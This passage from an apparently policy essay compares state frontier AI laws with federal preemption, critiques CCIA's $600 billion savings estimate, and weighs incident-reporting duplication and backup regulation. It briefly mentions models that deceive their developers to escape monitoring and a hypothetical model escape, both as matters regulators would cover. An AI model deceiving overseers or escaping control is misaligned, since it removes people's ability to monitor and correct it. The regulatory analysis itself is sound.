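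States could remove much of this burden without Congress. Since 2008, state financial regulators have run a shared online system through which mortgage companies apply for licences in many states. A similar system could let frontier developers file an incident report once and send it to every state that requires it.

A shared system would also keep officials better informed. In the hospital case, a developer that used all the time each law allows would tell California twelve days after it told New York and Illinois. The Illinois act lets officials pass the report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and "appropriate State agencies", but does not mention the authorities of other states. Each state would also interpret the shared definition itself. If Illinois officials decided that an attack like the one on Hugging Face was reportable, and California officials kept to their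 view that it was not, the developer could obey both states by reporting only to Illinois, and California would depend on Illinois to pass on the information.

### The other state AI laws

The figures that suggest a patchwork come mainly from laws on subjects other than frontier AI. CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) counted 1,134 AI bills introduced by state legislators in 2025 and 131 enacted, in 40 states. The trade group took its data from a National Conference of State Legislatures list last updated on 10 July 2025, eleven weeks before Newsom signed SB 53. The 131 laws therefore include none of the three frontier laws.

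Counts of other AI laws vary by source. The Transparency Coalition, which favours AI regulation, found just over 70 new laws in more than two dozen states by late November 2025, according to CFO Dive. It named deepfakes and chatbot safety as the most pressing subjects. States had also passed laws on AI in health care, insurance and policing.

Some of these laws do impose requirements that are hard to reconcile. Keith reported an example from CCIA's Matt Schruers, who cited rules that require online services to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they may collect or keep to do so. A service might solve this by checking a document and then deleting it, but the difficulty is still a real reason to harmonize age verification rules. It has little bearing on whether OpenAI can send one incident report to both California and New York.

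Schruers also warned that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most and might lead some services to leave a state. That is plausible for a start-up selling hiring software in twenty states. But the frontier laws exempt small companies from their heavier duties, and California's AI companies continued to attract huge investment in 2026, SB 53's first year in force. Investment might have been higher still without the law, but there is no visible sign that AI companies are leaving the state in large numbers.

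### CCIA's $600 billion

The best-known figure for the cost of state AI laws is CCIA's estimate that preempting them would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035. CCIA is a trade group that lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta. Its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that the government would save $39 billion on contracts and collect $561 billion in extra tax revenue.

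For the contracts, he began with the roughly $1.3 trillion that the government would spend on professional services over ten years. He took from CCIA's own research a finding that AI tools raise workers' productivity by 15 percent, and assumed, without a study to support it, that uniform rules would increase AI use at these firms by 20 percent. Multiplying the two percentages gives a saving of 3 percent, or $39 billion. This calculation works only if the increase means that an additional 20 percent of all workers start using AI. If half the workers already used it, a 20 percent increase would add only 10 percent of all workers, and the saving would fall to $19.5 billion.

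The tax estimate has a much bigger flaw. Wagener used a forecast from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI will raise GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035. Knowledge at Wharton described this as a forecast of AI's effect on the economy, but Wagener's table attributes the whole gain to federal preemption. The $561 billion estimate therefore assumes that AI would add nothing to the economy for ten years if the states kept their laws.

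The same table gives a lower figure if we assume that state laws would delay the entire national gain from AI by a year, which would be a very large effect for rules about deepfakes and safety plans. Each year's extra revenue would arrive a year later, so the Treasury would lose the last and largest instalment, $114 billion, from the ten-year total. That is about a fifth of CCIA's figure for tax revenue.

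Six months earlier, CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025) put the saving at up to $269 billion. In that version, Wagener assumed that AI makes workers 25 percent more productive on the tasks it helps with, and used a Goldman Sachs forecast of economic growth. With the new inputs, the contract savings fell from $65 billion to $39 billion and the tax revenue rose from $204 billion to $561 billion. He did not measure in either version how much state laws slow the adoption of AI, although his argument depends on it.

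No independent estimate of preemption's fiscal effect is publicly known. Broadband Breakfast noted that CCIA's $600 billion estimate rests on the group's own assumptions. The Chamber of Commerce has studied the cost of comprehensive AI regulation nationwide, but a federal rule would impose costs of that kind too. According to Fortune (2026), the Yale Budget Lab estimated AI's effect on the national debt and found that federal support for displaced workers could use up much of the fiscal gain. CCIA's total leaves out that spending and the cost of any harm that state laws might prevent.

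A single federal rule could be better or worse than the state laws, depending on its terms. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the June 2026 draft in Congress gave developers longer to report incidents than New York and Illinois do, and left out models that deceive their developers to escape monitoring. But it covered other kinds of incident even when they caused no harm, which the state laws do not. The July bill shortened the deadline to 72 hours and restored the coverage of deception. Congress can therefore improve on the state laws, but having a single rule did not by itself produce the improvement.

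### The argument for keeping the states

States acted first, and the federal bills borrow heavily from them. At a debate in December 2026, Utah's Doug Fiefia called the states "laboratories of democracy". The phrase goes back to a 1932 dissent in which Justice Louis Brandeis praised a state's freedom to try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country". A local licensing rule meets that condition, but a frontier AI law does not, because developers train one model for everyone. California has less than an eighth of the country's population, yet its laws can affect people in Texas, who cannot vote out California's legislators.

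An essay in Lawfare raised a different objection, that legislators rarely run their policy experiments like scientific ones. It said that they state no hypothesis, collect little data and seldom set an expiry date, and that laws are hard to repeal. The frontier laws partly address this. From 2029, Illinois officials must report on incidents every year and recommend changes to the act, and California officials must recommend updates to the definitions in their state's law. But researchers will have almost no comparison group, because the Illinois audits, which begin in 2028, will cover the same few companies that California and New York regulate. Researchers will be able to compare those companies before and after the audits, but not with similar developers that are not audited.

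State laws are more useful as draft text for Congress. Congress can see which definitions missed the Hugging Face attack and how companies responded when required to explain their revisions, and avoid repeating those weaknesses. Hung (2026) compares AI with telecommunications, self-driving cars and data privacy, and argues for cooperative federalism, in which the federal government works with state regulators instead of silencing them.

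The remaining argument is that a second regulator can act if the first fails. Suppose a federal office and a state office each had a one in five chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If their mistakes were independent, the chance of both missing it would be one in 25. In practice both would read reports from the same company, so a misleading test result would probably fool both. A second regulator helps more when the first knows about a danger and does nothing, perhaps because its officials have come to serve the companies they supervise. A company that wanted no oversight would have to win over several governments. States are open to pressure too, as Utah's dropped bill and California's dependence on AI money suggest, but the same pressure is unlikely to work on all of them at once.

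A state that acts as a backup regulator also has to be competent. Illinois has given the job to its emergency management agency, which will have to build new capacity to handle highly technical filings, according to Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments. Developers' fees can pay for at least some of the expertise, but secret information is harder to get. Federal scientists can test a model against classified knowledge of how weapons work, and intelligence agencies may know who is trying to misuse it. Some state security officials hold clearances, but they see only what federal agencies choose to share. For biological and nuclear risks, a state may be able to confirm that a developer ran its tests but not whether they were the right tests.

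### Three ways to divide the work

| | States alone | Federal ceiling | Federal floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest conflict | Two states order different repairs to one model | A state says its rule concerns a product in use; the developer says it concerns training | A state rejects a repair that federal officials have accepted |
| Likeliest duplication | One incident report to four offices, and two ownership filings | A federal case and a state lawsuit under general law over one incident | Federal and Illinois auditors check the same framework |
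| Likeliest gap | No state can judge a threat that turns on classified information | Federal officials do not act, and states may not | Each government assumes that the other is dealing with a report |
| Who decides whether a state law is stricter | Nobody needs to, because a developer must obey every state's law | Nobody, because a stricter law falls anyway; courts decide only whether it lies in the barred area | Courts, unless Congress names an agency |

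Between states, the conflict in the table is still hypothetical because today's laws leave repairs to the developer. It would become real if states gained the emergency powers that Newsom's advisers want. After a model escaped, California might order its developer to restore the previous version, while New York banned that version because it had found a fault in it. The patchwork argument is therefore weakest against laws that require documents and gets stronger as states gain real power over models.

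A federal ceiling would prevent that clash and make one government clearly responsible. Unclear responsibility contributed to the harm suffered by patients of the New England Compounding Center. But if federal officials misjudged a danger, or a president told them to leave the industry alone, states could use only their general laws, and a case might reach court months after the harm. The risk is greatest where Congress bars state rules on a subject before the federal ones take effect.

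Under a federal floor, a developer can usually satisfy both governments by following the stricter rule. That fails when their orders conflict and neither is stricter. For example, a state might require a developer to warn the public of a security flaw within a day, while federal officials want it kept secret until every hospital has installed a fix. Congress would have to decide in advance whose order prevails in an emergency, and require each government to tell the other when it starts or declines an investigation. In Massachusetts, state regulators and the FDA did talk, but the state's weak settlement did not prompt the FDA to step back in soon enough.

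How much a federal floor protects could depend on who compares state laws with it. In workplace safety, the federal Labor Department approves a state's programme if its standards are "at least as effective" as the federal ones. A specialist agency can make that comparison faster than a court and revise it as technology changes. But an agency judging AI laws would answer to a president, and Trump has tried to remove many of those laws. Courts are more independent of the White House, but a developer could spend years in litigation without knowing which deadline applied.

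The three states' laws already allow a developer to follow a federal rule instead of the state's own if the federal rule is strict enough. California and New York allow this only for incident reporting. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* notes that New York's office must withdraw its acceptance if the federal rule stops qualifying. In Illinois, compliance with an accepted federal rule can count towards the whole act, but only if the rule also requires audits substantially equivalent to the state's own. The three agencies could therefore reach different decisions about the same federal rule, and a developer would have to keep filing separately in any state that did not accept it.
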